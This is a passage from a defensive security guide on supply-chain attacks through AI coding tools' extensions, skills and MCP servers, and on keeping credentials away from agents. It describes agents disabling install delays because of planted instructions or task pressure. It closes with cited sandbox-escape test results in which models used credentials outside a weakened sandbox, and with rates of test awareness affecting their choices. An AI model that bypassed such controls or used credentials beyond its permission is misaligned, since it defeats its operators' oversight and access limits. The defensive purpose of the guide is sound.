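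The risk of waiting a week to update depends on where the flaw is. An attacker can often reach a flaw in a browser, or in an MCP server that accepts connections from the network, without any help from the user. A flaw in an extension that only formats code is usually much harder to exploit. Updates to browsers and operating systems should therefore skip the delay. For other software, updating promptly after a week's wait is still faster than many organisations manage. In an ENISA survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

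Urgent fixes need an exception, and a workable rule has four conditions:

1. A public security advisory describes the flaw, and the organisation runs an affected version.
2. The publisher confirms the new release somewhere other than the marketplace listing, such as on its own website.
3. Someone other than the person asking for the exception approves that single version and records its checksum.
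4. The exception ends when the version has passed the normal delay.

The second condition matters because an attacker who controls a publisher's marketplace account can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix. The fourth stops a temporary exception from becoming permanent. Recent versions of pnpm can exempt a single version of a package, which is much safer than exempting the package permanently. When the emergency is itself a malicious release, the organisation doesn't need an exception because it can go back to an older version that has already passed the delay.

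### Scanning

Marketplaces scan the extensions they publish, but the scans miss some malicious ones. The poisoned Nx Console passed the scans of both Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX. According to The Hacker News' *Vibe-Coded Malicious VS Code Extension Found with Built-In Ransomware Capabilities* (2025), the description of an extension called "susvsex" openly stated that it would compress, upload and encrypt the user's files when it first ran. Microsoft's marketplace still accepted it on 5 November 2025 and removed it by the next day, after a researcher had reported on it. The extension was set to attack only a test folder, so it probably did little harm.

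The best measurements come from skills. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two public registries that don't review what they list. They searched the scripts for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads keys or sends data to outside addresses, and had a language model check the written instructions. This flagged 4,287 skills. They then ran each of these in an isolated container with fake keys and recorded its network traffic and file access. Two reviewers examined the 762 skills that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious.

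That is 0.16% of the collection. Liu and colleagues probably missed some, because they never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each container after 60 seconds. A month later, Chen and colleagues sampled SkillsMP, one of the same registries, and found 83 malicious skills in 17,022, or about 0.5%, even though they counted only skills that leaked credentials. Liu and colleagues had found that 0.19% of the skills there were malicious.

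When malicious skills are this rare, most alarms are false. The best method that read the files without running them had a precision of at most 1.1%, so at least 98.9% of the skills it flagged were harmless or merely careless. Liu and colleagues also report that, in earlier work, Cisco's skill scanner rated 10.7% of skills as critical. If those rates held for an organisation choosing among 1,000 skills, the scanner would raise 107 critical alerts for one or two malicious skills. Staff who see a hundred false alarms will learn to ignore them. Running the skill and having a person review its behaviour raised precision to 99.6%, but few organisations can do that for every skill.

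Attackers also reuse their work, which makes blocking by publisher worthwhile. A single actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Koi found a similar concentration in early 2026 on ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the assistant once called ClawdBot and then Moltbot. It audited 2,857 skills, identified 341 as malicious and traced 335 of those to one campaign. The skills looked like ordinary tools, but their instructions required the user to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and browser data.

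A scanner that examines only a skill's own files may miss malware that the skill asks the user to install from elsewhere. An organisation can catch this by treating everything a skill asks the user to install as a separate extension that needs its own approval.

The release delay and fixed versions should also cover security scanners, since these can be compromised too. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* notes that TeamPCP, the group that claimed the GitHub breach, has compromised Trivy, a widely used scanner.

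### Human review

A human reviewer can notice things a scanner misses, especially code that does more than the skill's description says. Liu and colleagues found undocumented functions in all of the most sophisticated malicious skills they confirmed, and in none of the most basic ones. One skill they show was presented as a calculator, which has no reason to connect to the internet, but its script gave an attacker remote control of the computer. A reviewer can start by listing what the code reads, runs and sends, and then check each item against the description.

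The reviewer should read the raw file, since a skill can hide instructions in comments or invisible characters that do not appear on the formatted page. The reviewer should also read the code and the instructions together, because 76.3% of the credential leaks that Chen and colleagues confirmed were discovered only that way.

Review works much less well for editor extensions. Publishers usually compress an extension's code into a form that people can hardly read. In the tampered Claude Code extension, the malicious part came at the start of one such file, and the rest looked normal. A review also covers only one version, and a busy publisher may release several a week. An organisation can review only the extensions that handle credentials or send data to outside services, and rely on the delay for everything else.

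Thoughtworks argues that the teams using these tools should take first responsibility for them, with security specialists setting the common rules. That makes sense for deciding whether a tool is needed, because the team knows its own work, but a team that wants a new version should not approve its own exception to the delay.

### Extensions that agents and projects install

An agent installs packages with the same package manager as its user, so a delay in the user's settings covers both. But an agent that can run commands can turn the delay off with an option or edit the settings file. It may do this because the delay blocks its task, or because of a planted instruction like the text file that Forever Security described. The organisation should therefore apply the delay on the catalogue's server, where neither the agent nor its user can change it, and block direct access to the public registry.

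An administrator can also make Claude Code ask before it runs certain commands, such as `npm install`, or forbid them. Neither setting prevents every installation, because an agent can also download a script and run it, and users who are asked many times a day tend to approve without reading.

A project's files can also recommend editor extensions, define commands that run when the folder opens, and list MCP servers for the agent to start. VS Code opens an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode, which turns off automatic commands and many extensions until the user marks the folder as trusted. Claude Code asks before it starts a project's MCP servers. These prompts protect the user only if they appear before anything runs. Check Point Research showed that in older versions of Claude Code, a project's own settings could approve its MCP servers, whose commands then ran before the user could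 read the warning. Anthropic has fixed this.

Approval also has to expire when the content changes. Cursor once had a flaw (CVE-2025-54136) in which a user's approval of an MCP server still applied after someone changed the server's definition. An attacker could get a harmless server approved and later replace it with a malicious one without the user being asked again. Cursor has fixed this too.

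A project can become dangerous after a developer has trusted it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes Dustmaker, a credential stealer that plants or alters files in the hidden folders where projects keep settings for AI coding assistants. Help Net Security reported that in November 2026 an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to push another stealer into tens of thousands of repositories. Claude Code administrators can reduce this danger by permitting only the MCP servers on the organisation's own list, whatever the project's files contain.

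### The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

The Cursor case of 29 October 2026 is the hardest test of these controls because the attacker used a genuine extension's name and publisher. The attack began at Fireworks AI, a supplier that trained and ran AI models for Cursor. The two companies exchanged data through a shared storage area, and Fireworks exposed the access key that Cursor had given it. The same breach at Fireworks has also been linked to thefts from Uber and Notion, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

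The key was read-only, but it gave access to transcripts of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, which keeps a user's data out of model training. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026), some transcripts still contained unmasked credentials. The attacker used these to get into several online services that Cursor's staff used, and read archived code, emails, support data and credentials that customers had sent to the support team. Cursor says that under 0.05% of users had transcripts exposed and under 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed.

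This internal data included another credential, which let the attacker write to the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace. A cache stores copies of files so that they don't have to be fetched from their source each time. On 29 October the attacker put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there, under its real identifier. They were available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested them, but that figure counts possible deliveries, so the number of infected computers is probably smaller.

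Cursor removed the copies, closed the whole marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. It blocked the attacker's last known activity on 1 November. Cursor's *Security notice*, published on the day of the attack, named only version 2.1.313 of the extension. Cursor later named version 2.1.312 as well, so an organisation that searched its computers only once, using the original notice, could have missed some affected ones.

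Reports disagree on whether Open VSX also carried the tampered extension. Phorion, a security company that analysed the malware, said it had found the tampered version there. Help Net Security reported that Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, disputed this the next day. Cursor's first notice did not mention Open VSX, but its fuller report of 13 November did. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker had placed the tampered copies "directly on the cache", and reports that the attack did not compromise Open VSX. Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) gives the same account.

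Cursor's version is more believable because Cursor blamed its own systems when blaming Open VSX would have been more convenient. Phorion's mistake is understandable because Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX. Editors that download directly from Open VSX were therefore not exposed, and Microsoft has said that its own marketplace never carried the tampered version.

The table shows how each control would have done against this attack.

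| Control | Would it have kept the tampered extension out? |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of names and publishers | No, because both were genuine |
| Allowlist of versions | Yes, if it named only versions older than the two affected |
| Private catalogue | Yes, unless somebody copied the extension from Cursor's marketplace that day |
| Checksum | Yes, if the organisation had recorded it from a clean copy |
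| Automatic updates off | Yes, except for people who installed or updated by hand that day |
| Seven-day delay | Probably, but it depends on the date the delay counts from |
| Scanning | Possibly, if the scanner ran the extension and watched what it did |
| Human review | Unlikely, unless the reviewer compared it with a clean copy |

The delay is less certain to work here than one would expect from the 11 hours. An installer normally works out a version's age from its publication date in the marketplace. An attacker who can write to the cache may be able to replace a file that is already weeks old without changing its date or version number. The delay would then let the file through, and only a checksum would catch the change. An organisation that uses a delay should also record checksums for the versions it has approved.

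Sharma thinks organisations should watch what extensions do, because checking the publisher's name "doesn't help when the publisher is real". He argues that a coding extension that adds a key for remote login should be caught within seconds. That is a fair expectation for this malware, which wrote to a well-known file as soon as it loaded. But an attacker needed only about a minute to steal and use the Nx contributor's GitHub token.

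## Keeping secrets where the agent and its extensions cannot read them

Controls on installation sometimes fail, so an organisation also has to leave malicious code as little as possible to steal. The options below are ordered from weakest to strongest, judged by what malicious code could still take while running under the developer's own account.

In the sample laptop's starting state, code run by the agent or its extensions could copy eleven of the twelve credentials and still use them from another computer the next day. The exception is the temporary cloud session, which lasts 12 hours at most. This count treats the contents of the open password vault as one credential.

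### Plain files and environment variables

An extension runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read secrets the developer keeps in a plain file. Environment variables are no safer, because a key loaded in a terminal also reaches any agent launched there, the agent's MCP servers, and the install scripts of any package the agent adds.

Moving a key into a .env file makes it less likely that somebody will publish it with the code, but malicious code can still read the file. Keeping the key off the disk doesn't fully protect it either. Kurmi (2026), in *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised*, found that the malware in the compromised Nx Console extension also searched the memory of running programs on Linux.

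### The operating system's key store

Windows, macOS and most Linux desktops have a built-in encrypted store for passwords and keys. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) recommends using this store instead of plain files, even files that only their owner can read. The store protects secrets on a stolen disk or in a stray backup, and it protects them from malware that only searches for files.

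Codex can save its login in the operating system's key store. OpenAI's *Authentication* lists three settings for where Codex saves it: `file`, `keyring` and `auto`. With `auto`, Codex falls back to a plain text file if it finds no key store, so `keyring` is the safer choice.

The store protects secrets much less against code running as the user, because it normally unlocks when the user logs in. A malicious program can then request a secret from the store, or get it from the tool that saved it, such as GitHub's command-line tool.

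VS Code has a similar weakness. Its extensions store their secrets in one shared database, according to ControlPlane, a security consultancy. Any program the user runs can get the encryption key, so Netwrix concludes that a malicious extension can read other extensions' secrets.

In 2026 the security company LayerX found that the Cursor editor kept users' API keys and session tokens in a local database outside the operating system's key store. Any installed extension could read the database and send the keys elsewhere without a permission prompt or any action by the user. LayerX built a working demonstration and rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity.

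Cursor replied that a malicious extension has the same access as any other program on the machine, and that users have to decide what to trust. Cursor is right about the access, and moving the keys into the system's credential store would not have changed it. The more useful of LayerX's two recommendations is to isolate extensions from the editor's credential storage.

LayerX listed the flaw as unfixed on 28 April 2026. Paz's *CursorJacking*, on Akamai's website, also lists it as unfixed, but it repeats the April wording, so it doesn't show that anyone has checked again. Organisations should treat the flaw as open until Cursor announces a fix. An administrator can check a current version by saving a dummy key in Cursor and searching the database for it.

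Moving the sample laptop's credentials into the key store makes them harder to find, but code running as the developer can still request them, so the number of accessible credentials stays at eleven.

### A password manager's command-line tool

1Password, a password manager, has a command-line tool, `op`, that can give a secret to a single command. The developer keeps the GitHub token in the vault and starts GitHub's tool through `op`, which supplies the token each time, so the token does not have to be stored in a file. Hsu recommends this practice, and Nx had adopted it before the theft. But nobody checked that contributors followed it, and the attacker stole the token of one who did not. Nx now forbids direct use of GitHub's tool on developers' machines.

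#### Why an open session protects so little

A vault protects secrets from the agent only while it is locked. According to 1Password, one approval by fingerprint or password gives its command-line tool, `op`, access to a whole account, whose vaults may hold hundreds of items. The approval expires after 10 minutes without use, but each use resets that limit, up to a maximum of 12 hours. On macOS and Linux, the approval also covers programs started from the same terminal window.

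If the developer approves a GitHub command at 10:00 and installs a malicious package in the same window at 10:05, the package's install script runs inside the approved session and can read every item in the account without a new prompt. 1Password confirms that after one approval, any other `op` command in that window can use the account. Hsu's fix therefore protects the token while it is idle, but using the token opens a session that exposes the rest of the account.

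Kurmi found that the Nx Console thieves' program used `op`, 1Password's command-line tool, to list the vaults and retrieve secrets, which worked only if a session was open. The editor started the program in its own terminal, where 1Password should have asked for a new approval, so the program probably found fewer open sessions than a malicious package would. Neither Kurmi nor Hsu reports how many vaults it read. A new prompt offers little protection, though, because it names the account and the program, such as Terminal, but not the item requested. Someone who has just typed a command may approve it out of habit.

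Customers have asked 1Password to close this gap. The forum user integralist, in *Security concern with allowing Terminal complete access to my 1P account*, objected to giving a terminal access to a whole account, and others later asked to approve access one item at a time, citing the Nx theft. A 1Password employee answered that an attacker with the user's own permissions could get the data some other way, and that prompting for every command would annoy users for little benefit. The employee advised keeping 1Password locked on any machine that might be compromised.

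That answer is fair for an attacker who controls a computer for weeks, but less convincing for a package script that runs once and grabs whatever it can reach, which is how the Nx contributor lost a token. Requiring approval for each item would reduce the loss to such a script from a whole account to one secret. 1Password already does this in another product, which fills in website logins for Claude. The company says each approval there releases only the selected items, to one agent session, until that session ends.

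#### Hiding a secret from the agent

Some newer tools let an agent use a secret without seeing its value. 1Password offers an MCP server that lets an agent manage a project's settings, and says the server cannot return secret values to the agent. When the application runs, 1Password puts the values directly into the application's memory. The feature was in beta for Mac and Linux when 1Password described it.

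AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a similar method. The agent writes a reference to the secret, and a small wrapper program replaces it with the real value when starting the command. A second control blocks the agent from fetching the value directly.

These tools keep secrets out of transcripts and make it harder for a planted instruction to extract them. They do not stop a malicious extension, which runs outside the agent and can get secrets directly from the command-line tool or the application's memory. The agent still chooses which command receives a secret, so a command that prints its settings could put the secret back into the conversation.

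Suppose the developer moves eight of the sample laptop's credentials into the vault but leaves out the Kubernetes configuration, which its tool reads from a file, and the coding agent's login. While the vault is locked, a thief can steal only those two for use the next day. When the developer opens a command-line session, the number a thief can steal returns to eleven.

### Short-lived credentials issued after sign-in

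The next option is to replace permanent secrets with temporary ones that a service issues after the developer signs in. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) lists the main ways to do this. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure can issue temporary credentials, and GitHub can issue short-lived tokens that give access only to selected repositories.

Shortening a token's life from 90 days to one hour cuts the maximum time a thief can use it by a factor of 2,160. If the theft happens at a random point in the token's life, the thief has an average of 45 days left with a 90-day token and 30 minutes with a one-hour token.

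A shorter token life would not have prevented the Nx theft, but it would have limited how long the attacker could use what was stolen. The stolen GitHub token was in use for about 99 hours, from 20:43 on 11 May to 00:04 on 16 May. (Hsu gives five days and four hours, but the timestamps in the same account don't support that.) If the contributor's tool had held a one-hour token, the first would have expired by 21:43. The malware ran again at 21:34 and 21:36 and could have stolen a new one, but that would have expired by 22:36. When the attacker came back four days later, the login would have failed.

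A one-hour limit would not have stopped the first malicious change, which came within a minute of the install. The secrets that change was meant to extract might also have stayed valid for much longer than an hour.

On the sample laptop, this step removes four credentials:

- The developer deletes the permanent cloud key and uses temporary sessions instead.
- The Kubernetes cluster and the production database accept temporary logins issued through the same cloud sign-in. Many cloud-hosted systems support this, but an older database may not.
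- The company publishes its packages from a build system, so the laptop no longer needs a publishing token. Nx made this change for several repositories after the theft, using a method in which npm gives each build job a short-lived credential.

The last change needs a safeguard because the TanStack attacker published through this kind of arrangement. Nx also requires approval from someone other than the person who started the release.

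A thief could still use seven credentials the next day: the open vault, the GitHub token, the SSH key, the coding agent's login, the chat token, the AI model key and the payment test key. This assumes that the cloud sign-in expires at the end of the working day. Until it does, malicious code can keep requesting new sessions from the cloud tool, so Hsu tells victims to replace every credential their signed-in tools could have issued, as well as those on disk.

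#### How a stolen refresh token undoes the gain

A token's short life matters little to a thief who also has the refresh token. The table compares the cases.

| | One-hour token | 90-day token | One-hour token stolen with its refresh token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest use by a thief | 1 hour | 2,160 hours | Until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it |
| Average use, if stolen at a random moment | 30 minutes | 45 days | As above |
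| Status if nobody notices for a week | Expired | Up to 83 days left | Still working |

In 2026 thieves stole refresh tokens through codexui-android, an npm package that let people control Codex from a web page. The package worked as advertised and had about 27,000 downloads a week. Eriksen reports in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* that for about a month the package sent the user's Codex login file to a stranger's server every time it started. The file held the access token, refresh token and account identifier. The server's address resembled a common error-reporting service's, so the traffic looked routine. Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026) dates the disclosure to 27 May.

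Reviewing the public source code would not have revealed the theft, because the code that did it was only in the published package. Two Android apps by the same author also installed the package, and one had more than 10,000 installs. Eriksen says the author first claimed to have lost access to the npm account, then replaced that comment with one that did not address the findings.

Eriksen says the refresh token "doesn't expire", so a thief could impersonate the user indefinitely. OpenAI is less definite. It says Codex renews its tokens automatically while in use, and tells customers who copy the login file to let only one machine use each copy. One likely reason for this rule is that each renewal replaces the refresh token, as at many services. If so, a thief and the real user would eventually lock each other out, and an unexplained logout could be a sign of theft.

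The code did nothing if it found no login file, so this package would not have stolen logins from Codex users who had chosen the `keyring` setting. A thief could still write a version that reads the key store instead. For automated jobs, companies on ChatGPT Enterprise can avoid using a personal login. OpenAI's *Access tokens* describes tokens that an administrator can allow staff to create and that can expire after as little as one day.

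### A credential broker

A credential broker is a separate service that holds the secret and adds it to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees it. agentgateway (2026), from the makers of a proxy for AI agents, argues that a short-lived token is still a reusable secret held by a system that people don't trust with secrets.

#### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent on the sample laptop needs to open a pull request, a proposal to change the code in a GitHub repository. The steps below follow Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, which describes its open-source broker, Agent Vault. The logging step comes from Hartman's design.

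1. The agent writes an ordinary request to GitHub, but puts a placeholder such as `__github_token__` where the token should go.
2. A network setting sends the request to the broker instead of directly to GitHub.
3. The broker identifies the agent and looks for a rule that covers GitHub.
4. If it finds one, it decrypts the real token and substitutes it for the placeholder.
5. The broker forwards the request, which looks normal to GitHub.
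6. GitHub's answer returns through the broker to the agent.
7. The broker records the time, the agent, the service, the action and the decision in a log that it cannot later alter.

Traffic to GitHub is encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt it to make the substitution, and the programs on the laptop have to trust the broker's certificate. In Hartman's design, the broker rejects all requests if it cannot write to the log. This prevents unrecorded use, but a logging fault stops every agent.

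A thief who copies the placeholder gets nothing of value. But malicious code on the laptop may be able to send requests through the broker by copying whatever the agent uses to identify itself. Infisical therefore recommends making the broker reachable only from the agent's private network, so that a thief elsewhere cannot use the broker.

#### Available brokers and the evidence for them

Infisical also has a product that starts a coding agent such as Claude Code through a wrapper, which sends the agent's traffic to the broker. In Infisical's example, an agent calls the payment service Stripe without holding Stripe's key. NVIDIA says its OpenShell lets an agent use its AI model without holding the model's key. Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain offer brokers mainly for agents that run in hosted environments, so these brokers do little for an agent on a staff laptop.

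The evidence for brokers is mostly reasoning about their design. The vendors explain how their products work but don't report how they held up under attack. Hartman is more candid, going through eleven threats and stating what risk remains after each defence. However, the document is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and that version expired on 30 September 2026.

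Hartman prefers short-lived tokens wherever a service can issue them, because a broker that handles every request adds delay, can become a bottleneck, and stops every agent when it fails. Hartman also objects that such a broker must understand the request format of every service. Infisical's placeholder largely removes this problem, since the broker only has to find and replace a piece of text. On a laptop, the delay matters little if the broker is nearby, because an agent usually spends far longer waiting for its model. It makes sense to use short-lived tokens for cloud accounts and a broker for services that only offer permanent keys.

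Hartman and Infisical also differ on where the broker can run. Hartman says a home user can run every component on one machine with the same trust model as a large company. Infisical recommends a separate host, because two containers on one machine share the operating system's kernel, and a single kernel flaw would defeat the separation. Infisical's advice is better for staff laptops, because a broker running under the developer's own account would keep its secrets within reach of the same malicious extensions.

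The broker can also take over the sample laptop's GitHub token, chat token, AI model key and payment test key. The developer's own commands have to go through the broker too, or a copy of the GitHub token will stay on the laptop. A thief could still use the remaining three credentials the next day.

#### What a broker cannot prevent

The main limit of this approach, as DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* states, is that prompt injection can still make an agent attempt a call it shouldn't, though it cannot make the agent leak a secret it never held. If the broker's token can write to 60 repositories, a misled agent can damage all 60, and the log will show valid requests from the right agent. The remedy is to narrow the token's permissions.

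The broker should replace the placeholder with the real credential only in the fields where a service expects one. Infisical says its broker replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request. If that includes message text, an attacker could persuade the agent to post the placeholder as a public comment, and the broker would publish the real token.

A broker also does not control credentials that the agent finds elsewhere. If the agent can reach GitHub directly and finds an old token in a project file, it can bypass the broker's rules and log. Hartman recommends blocking direct connections at the network level instead of relying on the agent to use the broker.

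Finally, the broker becomes the most valuable target in the organisation, because it holds everyone's secrets. Hartman's example is LiteLLM, a program that passes companies' requests to AI providers and holds the keys to those providers. In March 2026 TeamPCP put a credential stealer into LiteLLM's published packages. Hartman cites estimates that the campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. The stealer took whatever it found on each machine, including SSH keys and database passwords, so those figures overstate the loss from LiteLLM's own key store. The attack still shows why an organisation has to apply release delays and fixed versions to the broker too.

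Hartman's main defence is to split the broker in two. One part decides whether to allow a request and never touches a secret. The other holds the secrets and acts only on signed decisions from the first, so an attacker has to break into the second part to steal them. The second part decrypts each secret only when it needs it and then erases it from memory. In an emergency, Hartman allows two people acting together to bypass the rules for 30 minutes by default, with the log still running and a review afterwards.

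### Keys bound to hardware

A service can make a stolen token useless by tying it to a key that the thief doesn't have. Hartman uses a standard for this called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The agent generates a private key and a matching public key, and the service ties the token to the public key. For every later request, the agent signs a short proof with the private key. The service checks both the token and the proof, so someone who copies only the token cannot use it.

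Hartman points out that a thief who copies the private key along with the token defeats this. That would be easy on a laptop that keeps both in ordinary files. The private key is much safer in hardware, either the security chip built into most recent laptops or a separate USB security key. The hardware creates the key, signs whatever the laptop sends it, and never releases the key.

Malicious code can't steal a key held in hardware, but while the code is running it can use the hardware to sign requests. A USB key that requires a touch for each signature makes this harder, though a person who expects to touch it for their own command may approve the wrong request. Many online services do not support DPoP, so for those Hartman has the broker check the proof and then add the real credential.

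The SSH key is the easiest credential on the sample laptop to protect in this way. Current SSH software can create a key that works only with a USB security key, and GitHub accepts such keys. A password manager is a weaker, software-based alternative. 1Password's *Get started* describes storing SSH keys in the vault, where 1Password uses them on request and records which application made each request. But an open `op` session covers the whole account, so it may expose the SSH key too.

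With the SSH key stored in hardware, the only credentials a thief could still use the next day are the open password vault and the coding agent's login.

### What has to stay on the laptop

The vault can't go into a broker because the developer needs to read passwords from it, but the organisation can make it less useful to an attacker. An `op` approval covers one account at a time, so administrators can keep production passwords in a separate account that the developer never opens on this laptop. They can also turn off the command-line connection for staff who don't use it. A developer who is about to run unfamiliar code should lock the vault first, since locking cancels all earlier approvals.

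The coding agent's login stays where the agent can read it, because the agent has to renew it. A company can replace the login with an API key for the AI model, held by the broker, as NVIDIA's OpenShell does, but staff may lose features. OpenAI warns that Codex users who sign in with an API key get limited or no access to some functions that depend on a ChatGPT workspace or its cloud services. A company that needs those functions should keep the login in the system's key store and make sure somebody can revoke it quickly.

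The temporary cloud session also remains because the developer's tools need it to reach the production account. It expires the same day, so it doesn't count towards the two. A thief could still copy a great deal of data in one hour, so the session should give access only to the part of the account that the day's work requires.

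## Giving the agent its own, narrower permissions

Even with a broker in place, a misled agent can damage all 60 repositories that the sample laptop's GitHub token gives access to. The organisation can limit that damage by applying least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. The organisation also has to decide whose account the agent uses.

### The developer's account or the agent's own

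An agent on a laptop normally acts as its user. When it opens a pull request with a developer's saved login, GitHub lists the developer as the author. The organisation can instead give the agent its own account. On GitHub this is usually a GitHub App, a registered program with its own name and list of permissions. Cloud platforms and many business services offer something similar, often called a service account.

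| | Agent uses the developer's account | Agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Logs show one name for both | Logs separate the two, but somebody still has to record who gave the agent its task |
| Revocation | Cutting off the agent can also log out the developer | An administrator can cut off the agent while the developer keeps working |
| Set-up work | None | Somebody registers the account on each service, chooses its permissions and reviews them later |
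| What breaks | Very little, because the agent can do whatever the developer can | Tools that accept only a person's login, and tasks that need a permission nobody thought of |

For a small team, running the agent under the developer's account has advantages. The agent can never do more than the person running it, and its access ends when that person leaves. A separate agent account can keep working for years after everyone has forgotten it. If the account is shared, it can also give people access they don't have themselves. For example, if a team's agent can read customer records, anyone who can give it a task can ask it for those records.

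A separate account for the agent is most useful when something goes wrong. If the agent shares the developer's login, an investigator who finds a strange change can't tell from the account name which of them made it. With a separate account, the investigator can tell them apart, and an administrator can suspend the agent at the first suspicion without stopping anyone's work.

GitHub Apps also offer a compromise, in which an app acts on a developer's behalf using a token that allows only what both the app and the developer are permitted to do. GitHub shows the app's badge beside the developer's name. By default this token lasts eight hours and comes with a refresh token, so the broker should hold both tokens.

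Giving an agent its own account can weaken code review. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, so when an agent works under the developer's name, a colleague has to approve the change. When the agent has its own account, GitHub treats the agent as the author, and the developer who gave it the task can approve the change alone. An organisation that relies on review by a second person should require two approvals for agents' pull requests.

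Agents that change shared code, or that work while nobody is watching, should have their own accounts. The set-up work is harder to justify for an agent that only edits files on its user's laptop.

### A token for fixing one bug

Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix a bug in the company's invoicing software, which is in one of the 60 repositories. The agent has to copy the code, run the tests on the laptop, upload its changes to a new branch (a separate line of work within the repository) and open a pull request. The organisation can set up the access like this:

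1. An administrator registers a GitHub App for agents and installs it only on repositories where agents may work.
2. For this task, the broker asks GitHub for a token that covers the invoicing repository alone. The token can read and change code and open pull requests. It has no administration rights and can't change the definitions of the repository's automated jobs.
3. A rule on the repository blocks direct changes to the main branch and requires approval from a named group of staff, so that an approval by the agent's own account doesn't count.
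4. The tests use invented invoices, so the agent needs no production password.
5. The broker gets a new token every hour, because GitHub's app tokens last an hour. At 18:00 it revokes the current one and stops issuing more.

The third step is necessary because GitHub's permission to change code covers every branch. That permission also lets its holder publish releases, so the organisation should restrict who can create the version tags that mark them.

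The table compares what a thief could do with this token and with the one that the command-line tool originally saved on the laptop.

| | Laptop's original token | Token for the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Copy code | From all 60 repositories | From one |
| Change the main branch | Directly, wherever no rule prevents it | Only if a member of staff approves the change |
| Approve other people's changes | Yes, in the developer's name | Its approval doesn't count |
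| Change repository settings | Wherever the developer is an administrator | No |
| Start automated jobs | In all 60 repositories | In one |
| Keep using it | Until somebody revokes it | For an hour at most |

Automated jobs are the main remaining danger in the table. Many repositories run their tests on every uploaded branch before anyone reviews it. A thief could hide code in a test, and the build server would run it with whatever secrets that job receives. The Nx attacker went after the secrets of automated jobs within a minute of stealing a token. Test jobs should hold no production secrets. On some plans, GitHub can also withhold deployment secrets until a named person approves the job.

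The token that GitHub's command-line tool normally uses can't be limited to a single repository. A developer who can't register an app can instead create a fine-grained personal access token, which can be restricted to one repository and given an expiry date. This takes a few minutes and provides most of the benefit of an app, although the agent's work still appears under the developer's name.

The narrow token will sometimes get in the way. If the bug is in a shared library in another repository, the agent has to stop until the developer requests access to that repository too. Developers will put up with this if a new token takes a minute to get, but if it takes a day they will go back to using their own.

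### Spending caps on AI model keys

The most useful limit on an AI model key is a spending cap. METR had none on the key that thieves used for three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the key drew on free credits from a model developer, and that METR could not cap spending on such keys. The thieves' use was also hard to distinguish from that of METR's researchers, who often generated heavy traffic themselves.

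The thieves used nearly $29,000 of credit a day. A cap of $100 a day would have kept the total to about $2,100 and still left room for a good deal of work. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), $100 buys 12.5 million tokens of input or 2.5 million tokens of output. A reasonable starting cap is twice what the person spent on their busiest day in the past month. Each person needs a separate key and cap, because a thief who uses up a shared allowance also stops everyone else's work.

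Before relying on a provider's spending cap, an administrator should set a very low one on a spare key and try to spend past it. Some caps only trigger a warning, and some take effect late because the provider adds up usage with a delay.

If the provider offers no cap, the organisation can still limit its losses:

- It can keep the key in a broker that counts each person's spending and refuses requests above a limit. This does not restrain a thief who has copied the key itself, so the key must never reach the laptop.
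- It can prepay a small balance in a separate account and turn off automatic top-ups.
- It can ask a provider that donates credits to release them in instalments.
- It can replace the key every week, which would have cut METR's three weeks of losses to one at most.

METR later added spending alerts where it could. An alert only works if someone reads it and revokes the key, so a spending cap is better wherever the provider offers one.

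### What agents do with credentials they come across

An agent with narrow permissions will sometimes be unable to finish its task, and may then use a broader credential if it finds one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models for this behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping the sandbox, and Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files placed outside it.

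The table sets those results beside a measure of test awareness from a separate set of audits. This is the share of audit transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The measure comes from Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2, as cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Test awareness affected a choice |
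|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | Not given |

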